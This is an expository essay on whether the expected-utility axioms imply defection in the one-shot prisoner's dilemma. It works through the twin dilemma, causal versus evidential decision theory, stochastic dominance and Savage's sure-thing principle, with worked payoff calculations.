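# Do the expected-utility axioms imply defection in one-shot dilemmas?

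## The one-shot dilemma and the claim that rational agents defect

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom can cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation devised a game with this structure in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story that made it famous. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Confessing corresponds to defecting, and staying silent to cooperating.

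Players face a one-shot dilemma only once, with no later round in which to reward or punish each other. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the colleagues did not always defect. John Nash pointed out at the time that this result left open whether defection would be the rational move in a single play.

Expected-utility theory is a theory of choice under uncertainty. It rates an option by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its best-known foundation, a short list of conditions (axioms) on an agent's preferences. Many writers have since argued that a rational agent obeys the axioms, therefore maximises expected utility, and therefore defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The question here is whether maximising expected utility does imply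 defecting.

### The payoffs

The two players are Row, who picks a row of the table, and Column, who picks a column. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* uses these four payoffs, which have traditional names: the temptation to defect (5), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1) and the sucker's payoff (0). Any four numbers ranked in the same order would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

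The numbers in the table are utilities, which measure how much a player wants each outcome, taking into account everything she cares about. They need not track money or years in prison. Suppose the figures were dollars and Row cared about every dollar equally, whoever received it. She would value mutual cooperation at 6, mutual defection at 2, and either of the lopsided results at 5. Cooperating would then be better for her against both a cooperator (6 rather than 5) and a defector (5 rather than 2), so she would not be in a prisoner's dilemma. But players can face the dilemma without being selfish. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people who rationally pursue goals of any kind can end up with less of what they want than if none of them had done so.

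### Acts, states and lotteries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the standard way decision theorists read such a table. The rows are acts available to the agent, and the columns are states, the ways the world might be that affect the result. An act and a state together determine an outcome, which a cell describes. For Row, then, Column's move is a state, just as tomorrow's weather could be. A preference is a ranking, such as Row's ranking of the outcome worth 5 above the outcome worth 3.

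Since Row does not know Column's move, she is choosing between lotteries, which *STEER* (2024), a test of economic reasoning for language models, describes as "probabilistic combinations of outcomes". If Row thinks that Column will cooperate with probability *q*, whichever move she makes herself, cooperating gives her 3 with probability *q* and otherwise 0, so its expected utility is 3*q*. Defecting gives her 5 with probability *q* and otherwise 1, so its expected utility is 1 + 4*q*, which is higher by 1 + *q*. At even odds, the expected utility is 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting.

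When the options include lotteries, the spacing of the payoffs matters as well as their order. With the payoffs above, Row should prefer a certain 3 to an even chance of 5 or 0, which has an expected utility of 2.5. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 7, the gamble's expected utility becomes 3.5, so Row should prefer it to the certain 3, even though the order of the four payoffs has not changed.

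Row can compare the two acts without using probabilities. One act dominates another if it is better in every state on a chosen list. Defecting dominates cooperating because it gives Row 5 instead of 3 in the left column and 1 instead of 0 in the right. To use this argument, Row needs to know her own payoffs but nothing about Column's payoffs, beliefs or character.

Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, and concludes that he should not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. Anyone who relies on dominance therefore needs some reason to think that the choice of act does not affect the states. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prisoners' separate cells are supposed to provide that reason.

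### The dilemma between twins

One variant of the game challenges that reason. It keeps the table and the separate cells but adds that the two players think alike and know it. Neither can affect the other, but each has excellent grounds for expecting that both will make the same move. Robert Nozick described such a dilemma between twins in 1969. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that this likeness makes the dilemma the same puzzle as Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already decided whether to put a million dollars in a box, based on a forecast of the agent's choice. Lewis allows the twin to be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or simply another person in the same predicament.

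Row can now reason in two ways. She can reason that she and her twin will make the same move, and that since mutual cooperation is worth 3 to her and mutual defection is worth 1, she should cooperate. Or she can reason that nothing she does will alter her twin's move, and that she should defect because defecting gets her 5 instead of 3 if the twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the twin defects.

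A commenter on the forum post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* proposed a game in which the players can influence each other's moves. After both have moved, the referee picks one of them at random and changes the other's move to match. With the payoffs above, cooperating then yields an average of 3 rather than 2 if the other player chose to cooperate, and 2 rather than 1 if the other chose to defect. Cooperation therefore dominates, which removes the puzzle. Twins' moves, by contrast, match because of what the twins are like, and Row cannot make her twin cooperate by cooperating.

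Two theories of rational choice make these lines of thought into general rules. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by how good the agent expects their effects to be. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the agent expects the world to be, given that she does them. Under CDT a twin should defect, while under EDT she should cooperate if she is confident enough that the other twin's choice will match hers. Both theories maximise an expected utility. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, writes them with a single formula in which they differ only in one term, the probability of an outcome given an act.

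Lewis favored defection, however alike the partners are and however certain they are of deciding alike. In his version, each player can take a thousand dollars, and receives a million if and only if the other player doesn't take his own thousand. If utility is proportional to money, the two theories conflict as soon as a player's estimate of the chance of a match, averaged over her two possible choices, exceeds 0.5005. The threshold is this low because the stakes are very lopsided, and it would be much higher for the payoffs in the table above. The conflict therefore doesn't require perfect duplicates, and Lewis thought real prisoners' dilemmas "deplorably common". The right choice is still disputed. Joyce (2016), in *Causal decision theory*, remarks that many will find the twin's choice easy but disagree about what it should be.

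### The inference

The argument from the axioms to defection has four steps:

1. A rational agent's preferences obey the expected-utility axioms.
2. An agent whose preferences obey the axioms maximises expected utility.
3. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives an agent more utility than cooperating, whatever the other player does.
4. So a rational agent defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

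The first two steps are widely accepted. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), for example, presents the von Neumann–Morgenstern result as a proof that any agent who follows a few simple axioms has a utility function and acts to maximise its expected value. The third step follows directly from the table. The fourth is suspicious because the twin who follows EDT can accept that 5 beats 3 and that 1 beats 0, and she maximises an expected utility, yet she cooperates. A defender of the inference has to explain where she goes wrong, and it is not obvious that she violates an axiom.

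Published versions tend not to address this point. In *Introducing Quantum-Like Influence Diagrams for Violations of the Sure Thing Principle*, Moreira and Wichert (2018) aim to model how people depart from expected-utility theory. They define choosing a strategy as "irrational" if it fails to maximise expected utility or violates the theory's axioms, and they call defection in the prisoner's dilemma "fully rational". Their payoffs come from an experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992: 85 for defecting on a cooperator, 75 for mutual cooperation, 30 for mutual defection and 25 for cooperating with a defector. Because the player does not know the other's move, Moreira and Wichert assign each possible move a probability of 0.5. Defecting then has an expected utility of 57.5, and cooperating has an expected utility of 50.

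The arithmetic is correct, but both calculations use the same probability, 0.5. A player who was sure that the other player's choice matched hers would calculate 30 for defecting and 75 for cooperating, even though she knew no more about what the other player had actually done. Moreira and Wichert justify the 0.5 by the player's ignorance. They give no reason for assuming that her estimate stays the same whichever act she is considering, and the result depends on that assumption.

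The assumption also affects how they read the data. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, 97% of players defected when they knew the other had defected, 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. Later experiments by Li and Taplin found a smaller drop on average, and none in some games. Moreira and Wichert treat the drop as a violation of Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which is commonly taken to imply that someone who would choose an act on learning that something is true, and also on learning that it is false, should choose it without knowing. But a player who follows EDT could produce the same pattern. She defects once she knows the other's move, because her own choice is then no longer evidence about it, and she may cooperate when she doesn't know it. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether any of the subjects reasoned this way.

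*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arrives at defection on different grounds. It scores language models for rationality in several fields, and in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma the score is the rate of defection. The standard is Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves from which no player gains by changing only her own move, and mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium. This goes beyond the axioms, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues do not defend it as a standard of rationality. The players are copies of the same model. If the copies knew this, they would be close to Lewis's replicas, and a model that cooperated for EDT's reasons would score lower for it.

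The forum post mentioned above argues for the opposite conclusion, but its argument also has a gap. It claims that two rational players in a symmetrical game must decide alike, so they can only both cooperate or both defect, and they prefer to both cooperate. One commenter objected that two rational agents may use quite different decision procedures, so their rationality doesn't guarantee that they decide alike. This objection seems logically right to me, because it is a further assumption about the players that their decisions match, just as a fixed *q* is.

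Another commenter, who teaches game theory at Smith College, defended the textbook answer by defining a dominant strategy as one that a rational player always plays. The commenter admitted to trying to win through definitions. Under that definition, step 4 follows from step 3 without using the axioms in steps 1 and 2.

### Questions the inference raises

Step 2 is about lotteries, but the players choose between acts, so the argument needs a rule that assigns a lottery to each act. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explicitly assumes that each possible action comes with a lottery of outcomes before considering what happens to agents who break the axioms. Does the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supply this rule, or does the rule have to come from somewhere else?

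Step 3 compares two cells in the same column, so it needs a reason for holding Column's move fixed while Row changes hers. *A case for cooperation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the assumed independence of the players the core issue. "Independence" could mean that Row's act has no effect on Column's move, or that it gives her no evidence about that move. For twins, only the first is true.

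Can Row rank the outcomes exactly as the table does and still prefer to cooperate? One might think not, because if the payoffs already reflect everything she cares about, they settle what she prefers to do, and her cooperating would show that the table misdescribed her.

Unlike the weather, Column is trying to predict Row's move while she tries to predict his, so it is unclear where her probabilities for his move should come from. Altair notes that EDT cannot reach a decision in the ordinary dilemma until someone specifies how likely the various common causes of the two choices are.

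It also matters whether the agent is choosing an act or a disposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Newcomb's problem, some causal decision theorists grant that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition in advance even though the act it later produces is irrational. Should an agent who could have chosen a plan before the game follow it, or decide again when it is time to act?

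*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* supports step 1 with the familiar argument that an agent who breaks the axioms would agree to a series of bets that is bound to lose. If an argument of this kind succeeds, and every capable agent comes to maximise expected utility, would that tell us what such an agent does when it meets its twin?

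## What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves and what it leaves open

The theorem is about an agent who ranks lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to outcomes. Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that an outcome is a description that captures everything the agent cares about. Game theorists usually label the four outcomes of Row's dilemma T (the temptation, worth 5), R (the reward, 3), P (the punishment, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0).

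The prizes in a lottery can themselves be lotteries. Mixing *L* and *N* with weight *a* means getting *L* with probability *a* and otherwise *N*, written *aL* + (1 − *a*)*N*. If *L* gives R for certain and *N* gives an even chance of T or S, an equal mixture gives R with probability 1/2 and T and S with probability 1/4 each. The theorem treats this two-stage gamble as the same lottery as a one-stage gamble with those overall probabilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, counts this as a separate axiom, Reduction, while Gustafsson treats it as a background assumption. Someone who enjoys the suspense between the stages would violate Reduction.

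### The four axioms

Write *L* ≽ *M* if the agent finds *L* at least as good as *M*, and *L* ≻ *M* if she strictly prefers *L*. The axioms are:

- Completeness: for any lotteries *L* and *M*, either *L* ≽ *M* or *M* ≽ *L*, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries, though she may find them equally good.
- Transitivity: if *L* ≽ *M* and *M* ≽ *N*, then *L* ≽ *N*.
- Continuity: if *L* ≻ *M* ≻ *N*, there are weights *a* and *b*, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that *aL* + (1 − *a*)*N* ≻ *M* ≻ *bL* + (1 − *b*)*N*. A small enough risk of the worst option doesn't spoil the best one, and a small enough chance of the best doesn't redeem the worst.
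- Independence: for any *L*, *M* and *N*, and any weight *a* above 0 and at most 1, *L* ≽ *M* if and only if *aL* + (1 − *a*)*N* ≽ *aM* + (1 − *a*)*N*. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

A player who would rather have mutual cooperation for certain than T with any risk of S, however tiny, violates continuity.

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, writes the axioms out for Lean 4, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The continuity axiom as printed there is too strong because it also covers the case in which *M* is exactly as good as *L*. Some mixture of *L* with something worse would then have to be preferred to *L* itself, which independence rules out. Only an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries could satisfy all the axioms. The version of continuity above avoids this problem by using strict preferences.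 Gustafsson cites several published proofs of the standard theorem.

Independence is the most controversial of the four axioms. The best-known counterexample comes from the economist Maurice Allais, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version with an urn of 80 red balls, 19 green balls and 1 blue ball. In the first choice, A pays £1,000 on green or blue, and B pays £1,200 on green only. In the second, C pays £1,000 whatever the color, and D pays £1,000 on red, £1,200 on green and nothing on blue. Many people choose B over A and C over D. The two choices differ only in what a red ball pays, which is nothing under both A and B and £1,000 under both C and D. Without the red balls, each choice is between £1,000 for certain and a 95% chance of £1,200, so an agent who obeys independence and prefers B to A must also prefer D to C.

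According to the textbook, wanting predictability is not incoherent. But Gustafsson thinks rationality requires independence, because people who violate it can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

### Building the utility scale

The proof constructs a utility function from the agent's indifferences. For Row, T is the best outcome and S the worst. Suppose she can choose between R for certain and a gamble that yields T with probability *a* and otherwise S. She prefers the gamble when *a* is close to 1 and R when *a* is close to 0, and at some value in between she is indifferent.

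Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state continuity in a form that helps show why Row is indifferent between the gamble and R at some weight. The set of weights at which the gamble is at least as good as R includes its boundary points, and so does the set at which R is at least as good as the gamble. By completeness, the two sets together cover everything from 0 to 1. Two such sets can't cover an unbroken interval without sharing a point, and at a shared point Row is indifferent. Independence implies that Row always prefers the gamble with a higher chance of T, so there is only one such point.

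The utility of R is the chance of T at which Row is indifferent between certain mutual cooperation and a gamble between T and S. With the standard payoffs it is 0.6, and the same procedure gives utilities of 0.2 for P, 1 for T and 0 for S. Multiplying by 5 produces the numbers in the table. The "3" in the top left cell therefore describes the risks Row would take. She would give up certain mutual cooperation for the gamble if the chance of T were above 60%, and refuse if it were below.

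Row can compare all other lotteries by substitution. Suppose she faces an even chance of R or P. By independence, she is indifferent to replacing R with its 60% gamble and P with its 20% gamble. The only final prizes are now T and S, and her overall chance of T is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is also the expected utility of the original lottery. Any lottery reduces to some chance of T in this way, and Row prefers a larger chance to a smaller one, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

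The theorem can now be stated exactly. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function *u*, giving each outcome a number, such that

*L* ≽ *M* exactly when Σ *L*(*x*)*u*(*x*) ≥ Σ *M*(*x*)*u*(*x*),

where *L*(*x*) is the probability of outcome *x* in lottery *L* and each sum runs over all the outcomes. The theorem also has a uniqueness clause. If *u* and *v* both represent the same preferences, then *v*(*x*) = *cu*(*x*) + *d* for some positive constant *c* and some constant *d*.

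By the uniqueness clause, the zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so payoffs of 30, 10, −10 and −20 represent the same preferences as 5, 3, 1 and 0. Relative distances are the same on both scales, with R 60% of the way from S to T. Since each player's scale has its own zero and unit, Row's 3 and Column's 3 can't be compared.

### Lotteries without acts

The theorem is about a ranking of lotteries over outcomes. It does not include acts, an opponent or causes. Each lottery comes with its probabilities already specified, as in a choice between two roulette bets.

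According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern had objective chances in mind, but the probabilities in their theorem could also be the agent's degrees of belief or the degrees of belief that her evidence warrants. The theorem represents preferences over lotteries, which takes only a utility function. The encyclopedia's companion entry, on rivals to expected utility, distinguishes this from representing preferences over acts, which takes a utility function and a probability function together.

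Row must choose between cooperating and defecting, and neither act comes with a list of probabilities. To apply the theorem, she needs an act-to-lottery map, a rule that assigns a lottery to each act. She must also act on her preferences, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes is a separate assumption.

As Altair's formula showed, EDT and CDT differ only in the probability of an outcome given an act. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* traces this difference to how each theory imagines a world in which the agent performs the act. EDT adjusts everything in that world that correlates with the act, while CDT changes as little as it can besides the act. The paper favors a newer theory, functional decision theory, which changes more than CDT does and less than EDT. All three theories then multiply each outcome's probability by its utility and add the results,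 as the von Neumann–Morgenstern formula prescribes.

### Two agents with the same preferences

An example with two imaginary players shows that the axioms do not imply defection. Ada and Bea each play as Row, against different opponents. Both have utilities of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for the four outcomes and rank all lotteries by expected utility, so both satisfy every axiom.

Ada thinks her opponent will cooperate with probability 0.9 if she cooperates and 0.1 if she defects. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 to her, and defecting is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so she cooperates. Bea thinks her opponent will cooperate with probability 0.5 whatever she does. Cooperating is then worth 1.5 to her, and defecting is worth 3, so she defects.

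| Lottery | Expected utility | Which act it is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 chance of T, 0.5 of P | 3 | defecting, for Bea |
| 0.9 chance of R, 0.1 of S | 2.7 | cooperating, for Ada |
| 0.5 chance of R, 0.5 of S | 1.5 | cooperating, for Bea |
| 0.1 chance of T, 0.9 of P | 1.4 | defecting, for Ada |

If someone offered Ada and Bea these four lotteries directly, with dice to settle the results, they would rank them identically, and they would agree about every other lottery too. They differ only in which lottery they think each act leads to. Both satisfy the axioms, yet Ada cooperates and Bea defects, so the axioms imply neither defection nor cooperation.

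Ada has also read the table correctly. Like the twin who follows EDT, she accepts that defecting gives her a higher payoff whichever move her opponent makes. A causal decision theorist will say her mistake is to treat her own cooperation as a reason to expect her opponent's, although it does not cause his. That may be right, but she could correct this mistake and reason as Bea does without changing her preference between any two lotteries, and the theorem is only about those preferences.

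### How likely a match has to be

Ada's 0.9 is higher than it needs to be. Let *m* be the match probability, the probability that the other player does the same as Row, given what she does, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same for both of her acts. Cooperating gives her R if the moves match and S if they don't, so its expected utility is *m*R + (1 − *m*)S. Defecting gives her P if they match and T if they don't, so its expected utility is *m*P + (1 − *m*)T. Cooperating comes out ahead when

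*m*(R − P) > (1 − *m*)(T − S),

which rearranges to

*m* > (T − S) / ((R − P) + (T − S)).

For the standard payoffs, the threshold is 5/(2 + 5) = 5/7, or about 71%. For Lewis's version, with its million and thousand dollars, it is 1,001/2,000, or 0.5005, as he found. For the payoffs in Shafir and Tversky's experiment (85, 75, 30 and 25), it is 60/105, or about 57%.

The threshold is above one half in every prisoner's dilemma, because T is better than R and P is better than S, which makes T − S larger than R − P. It is below 1 because R is better than P. So in every prisoner's dilemma, cooperating has the higher expected utility at some match probability below 1, for a player who uses these conditional probabilities. Changing the zero or the unit of the utility scale doesn't move the threshold, since it is a ratio of differences.

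The match probability may also depend on what Row does. Let *x* be the probability that Column cooperates if Row cooperates, and *y* the probability that Column cooperates if Row defects. With the standard payoffs, Row's expected payoff is 3*x* from cooperating and 1 + 4*y* from defecting, so cooperating is better when 3*x* > 1 + 4*y*. If *x* is 0.9, *y* has to be below 0.425. If *x* is one third or less, no value of *y* is low enough. If *x* and *y* are equal, the inequality never holds, which is why Bea would defect whatever single probability she settled on.

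### Deriving defection from equal probabilities

Bea's case also shows that the argument can be repaired by adding the premise that Column cooperates with the same probability *q* whichever act Row chooses. Cooperating is then the lottery *q*R + (1 − *q*)S, and defecting is the lottery *q*T + (1 − *q*)P. The independence axiom now implies, in two steps, that Row prefers defecting.

Start with cooperating and replace S with P, which Row prefers. The rest of the lottery, a chance *q* of R, stays the same, so by independence she prefers the result, *q*R + (1 − *q*)P. Next replace R with T, which she also prefers. The rest of the lottery is now a chance 1 − *q* of P, and it too stays the same, so by independence she prefers *q*T + (1 − *q*)P, which is defecting. By transitivity, she prefers defecting to cooperating. (If *q* is 0 or 1, one of the steps changes nothing and the other does all the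 work.)

The first step adds 1 − *q* to the expected utility and the second adds 2*q*, so defection's expected utility exceeds cooperation's by 1 + *q*.

This derivation is valid, and it probably explains why so many people believe that the axioms alone imply defection. But both steps require the two lotteries to have the same probabilities. Ada gets R with probability 0.9 if she cooperates, and T with probability only 0.1 if she defects. Improving the outcomes while holding the probabilities fixed cannot turn the cooperating lottery into the defecting lottery, so independence does not require her to prefer defecting.

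### Defecting without the axioms

Once the probabilities are equal, the argument needs only an assumption weaker than the independence axiom. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least that good, and a higher chance for some outcome. The two acts compare as follows:

| Chance of an outcome at least as good as | Cooperating | Defecting |
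|---|---|---|
| P | *q* | 1 |
| R | *q* | *q* |
| T | 0 | *q* |

For every *q*, defecting does at least as well as cooperating in every row and better in at least one, so it stochastically dominates cooperating. The comparison uses only Row's ranking of the four outcomes, so it holds however far apart their utilities are, and even if Row has no utility function.

Many agents who violate independence still respect stochastic dominance. Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982 as "anticipated utility", describes one family of them. Such an agent values a lottery by starting with the value of its worst outcome and adding the gain from each step up to a better one. Each gain is multiplied by a weight *w* that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. If *w* equals that chance, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use the square of the chance,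 which gives unlikely gains less weight.

Squaring reproduces the common choices in Allais's problem. If utility is proportional to money, option A is worth 0.2² × 1,000 = 40, and option B is worth 0.19² × 1,200, or about 43. Option C is worth 1,000, and option D is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.19² × 200, or about 987. The agent prefers B to A and C to D, so she violates independence.

In the dilemma with equal probabilities, this agent values cooperating at 3*w*(*q*) and defecting at 1 + 4*w*(*q*). Defecting is therefore worth 1 + *w*(*q*) more, which is the earlier expression with a distorted probability in place of *q*. Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002) treats maximin, the rule of judging each option by its worst possible result, as the extreme case of rank dependence. If Row is unsure what Column will do, she also defects under maximin, because the worst result of defecting is 1 and the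 worst result of cooperating is 0.

Completeness isn't needed either. The MIT notes cite work by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) on agents who can't compare every pair of lotteries. A set of utility functions represents such an agent's preferences, and she ranks one lottery at least as high as another only when every function in the set does. If every function puts T above R and P above S, defecting has the higher expected utility under each of them, so she prefers it, even if she can't compare getting R for certain with a gamble between T and S.

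Some violations of the axioms do lead to cooperation. For example, a player who dislikes variability might score a lottery by its average payoff minus its variance (the average squared distance from that average). At *q* = 0.5, cooperating has an average of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, for a score of −0.75. Defecting has an average of 3 and a variance of 4, for a score of −1. She therefore cooperates, even though she thinks Column is equally likely to cooperate or defect whatever she does. But she would also choose a certain 0 over an even chance of 5 or 0, which few people would call rational.

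Other violations of stochastic dominance look more sensible. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes Mark Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children. She slightly prefers giving it to Ben over Abbie, but most of all she wants to toss a coin, because that is fair. The toss lowers the chance of the outcome she prefers, so she violates stochastic dominance if the outcomes are just "Ben gets the treat" and "Abbie gets the treat". According to the textbook, her preferences are surely rational. One way to save the principle is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that winning the treat in a fair toss and being handed it count as different outcomes.

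We can compare the choices of the expected-utility maximizer with those of the cautious agent who squares her chances, first using Bea's probabilities and then Ada's.

| | Bea's probabilities (0.5 either way) | Ada's probabilities (0.9 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | cooperate 1.5, defect 3 | cooperate 2.7, defect 1.4 |
| Rank-dependent utility, *w* = chance squared | cooperate 0.75, defect 2 | cooperate 2.43, defect 1.04 |

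Both agents defect with Bea's probabilities and cooperate with Ada's. Their choice here depends on which lottery they assign to each act, not on whether they obey the independence axiom.

### The premises that remain

An argument for defection can therefore do without most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern apparatus. These premises are enough:

1. Row prefers T to R, and P to S.
2. Each act amounts to a lottery, and Column cooperates with the same probability in both lotteries.
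3. Row prefers any lottery that stochastically dominates the alternative.
4. Row chooses the act whose lottery she prefers.

Ada accepts all of this except the assumption that Column is equally likely to cooperate whether Row cooperates or defects. A defender of defection could try to do without exact equality, but defecting stops stochastically dominating cooperating as soon as Column is even slightly likelier to cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, for example, cooperating gives Row a 60% chance of an outcome at least as good as R, and defecting gives her only 40%. The order of the outcomes then no longer settles which act is better, so Row has to use the utility scale that the theorem provides, which she didn't need when the probabilities were equal. On that scale, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6, so defecting is still better.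 But if R were worth 4.5 instead of 3, cooperating would be worth 2.7 and would be the better choice.

Textbooks often build the shared probability into the setup of a decision problem. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the states in an adequate decision matrix are independent of the acts, which "suggests" that the agent should think a state as likely given one act as given another. This is a rule for constructing decision matrices, and no axiom about preferences supports it. The rule is harmless when the states are weather conditions and the acts are taking or leaving an umbrella, but twins who know they think alike have good reason to reject it.

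## States, acts and three meanings of independence

Ada and Bea disagree about one premise, that Column is as likely to cooperate if Row cooperates as if she defects. Decision theorists often call this premise "independence", but they use the same word for one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and for a claim about causes. Someone can accept the axiom without accepting the premise, though the shared name makes this easy to miss.

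| Kind of independence | What it requires | Does it hold for twins? |
|---|---|---|
| The independence axiom | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged | It can, whichever move they make |
| Probabilistic independence of acts and states | Each state is as likely given one act as given another | No |
| Causal independence of acts and states | The agent's act has no influence on which state obtains | Yes |

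In the right-hand column, the acts are one twin's moves and the states are the other twin's moves. The independence axiom concerns only preferences between lotteries, while the other two conditions concern how acts relate to states. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* also lists logical independence, which is too weak to make dominance reasoning safe because it requires only that every combination of act and state be possible.

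### Where dominance reasoning fails

The same chapter gives numbers for the student who reasons that, pass or fail, studying is no fun.

| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Study** | 1 | −8 |
| **Don't study** | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better whether the student passes or fails. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. If she used 90% as her probability of passing for both acts, not studying would be worth 4.3.

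All four combinations of act and result are possible, so the acts and states are logically independent. They are not probabilistically or causally independent, because studying makes passing more likely by helping to bring it about. Since both of these kinds of independence fail, the example doesn't show which one dominance reasoning needs.

Robert Nozick looked for cases in which only one of these kinds of independence fails. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, retell his story of Joe, whose father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inheritable disease that is genetically linked to an academic bent. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but he reasons that choosing athletics would make it less likely that he is Stu's son. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career for that reason, because Joe can't change who his father is. Joe's choice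 is evidence about who his father is but has no influence on it, and a twin's move is related to her partner's move in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a twin's cooperation "auspicious but not efficacious".

### Savage's framework

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention states, so we cannot use it to decide which kind of independence to require. Savage's later theory includes them. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) defines a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". An outcome is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. In Savage's example, a man finishing an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl is the act that assigns a six-egg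 omelet to the state in which the egg is good, and no omelet to the state in which it is rotten.

Joyce (1999) explains in *Savage's Theory* that Savage wanted to justify maximizing expected utility by deriving it from plausible conditions on preference. Savage infers probabilities from the agent's choices, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern start with them. For example, if someone with a brown egg and a white egg would rather have a prize depend on the brown one being good than on the white one being good, she thinks the brown one is more likely to be good.

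Savage's representation theorem says that if an agent's preferences meet his postulates, there is exactly one probability function *P* on sets of states, together with a utility function *u*, such that she ranks acts by expected utility. For a finite list of states, the expected utility of an act *f* is

Σ *P*(*s*)*u*(*f*(*s*)),

where *f*(*s*) is the outcome of *f* in state *s*. As with von Neumann and Morgenstern, only the zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary.

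The formula weights every act's outcomes with the same *P*. Elliott (2017) explains why in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*. Savage assigns probabilities only to sets of states. Each state is compatible with every act, so "Row cooperates" isn't a set of states and has no probability. If Column's moves are the states, Row therefore can't express the probability that Column cooperates given that she does. She has accepted probabilistic independence just by writing the problem in this form, before considering any postulate.

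### The sure-thing principle

Savage introduces his best-known postulate with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying some property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he concludes that he should buy now.

Savage considers this statement loose because it relies on an undefined notion of knowing. Under his formal version, the sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same outcome in some states, their ranking doesn't depend on what that shared outcome is. The principle resembles the independence axiom, since under both, whatever two options have in common doesn't affect their ranking.

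The loose version can go wrong in the same way as dominance reasoning. The student would rather not have studied if she knew she was going to pass, and also if she knew she was going to fail, but it doesn't follow that she shouldn't study. The businessman's reasoning works because buying the property neither affects the election nor gives him evidence about it.

### Defection from two states

If Row's two states are "Column cooperates" and "Column defects", then cooperating is the function that gives her R in the first state and S in the second, and defecting is the function that gives her T in the first and P in the second. A third function would give her R in the first state and P in the second.

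The sure-thing principle can replace the independence axiom in the earlier two-step derivation. Row prefers the third act to cooperating because it is better in the only state where the two differ. She prefers defecting to the third act for the same reason. By transitivity, she prefers defecting to cooperating.

Savage proves a general dominance theorem along these lines from his first three postulates. The first makes preferences complete and transitive, and the second is the sure-thing principle. The third requires the agent to rank any two outcomes the same way in every state she considers possible. To make this plausible, Savage insists on describing outcomes fully. For someone choosing between a bathing suit and a tennis racket to buy for a picnic, an outcome should be something like "a refreshing swim with friends" rather than owning a bathing suit, because the value of owning one depends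 on whether there is water nearby.

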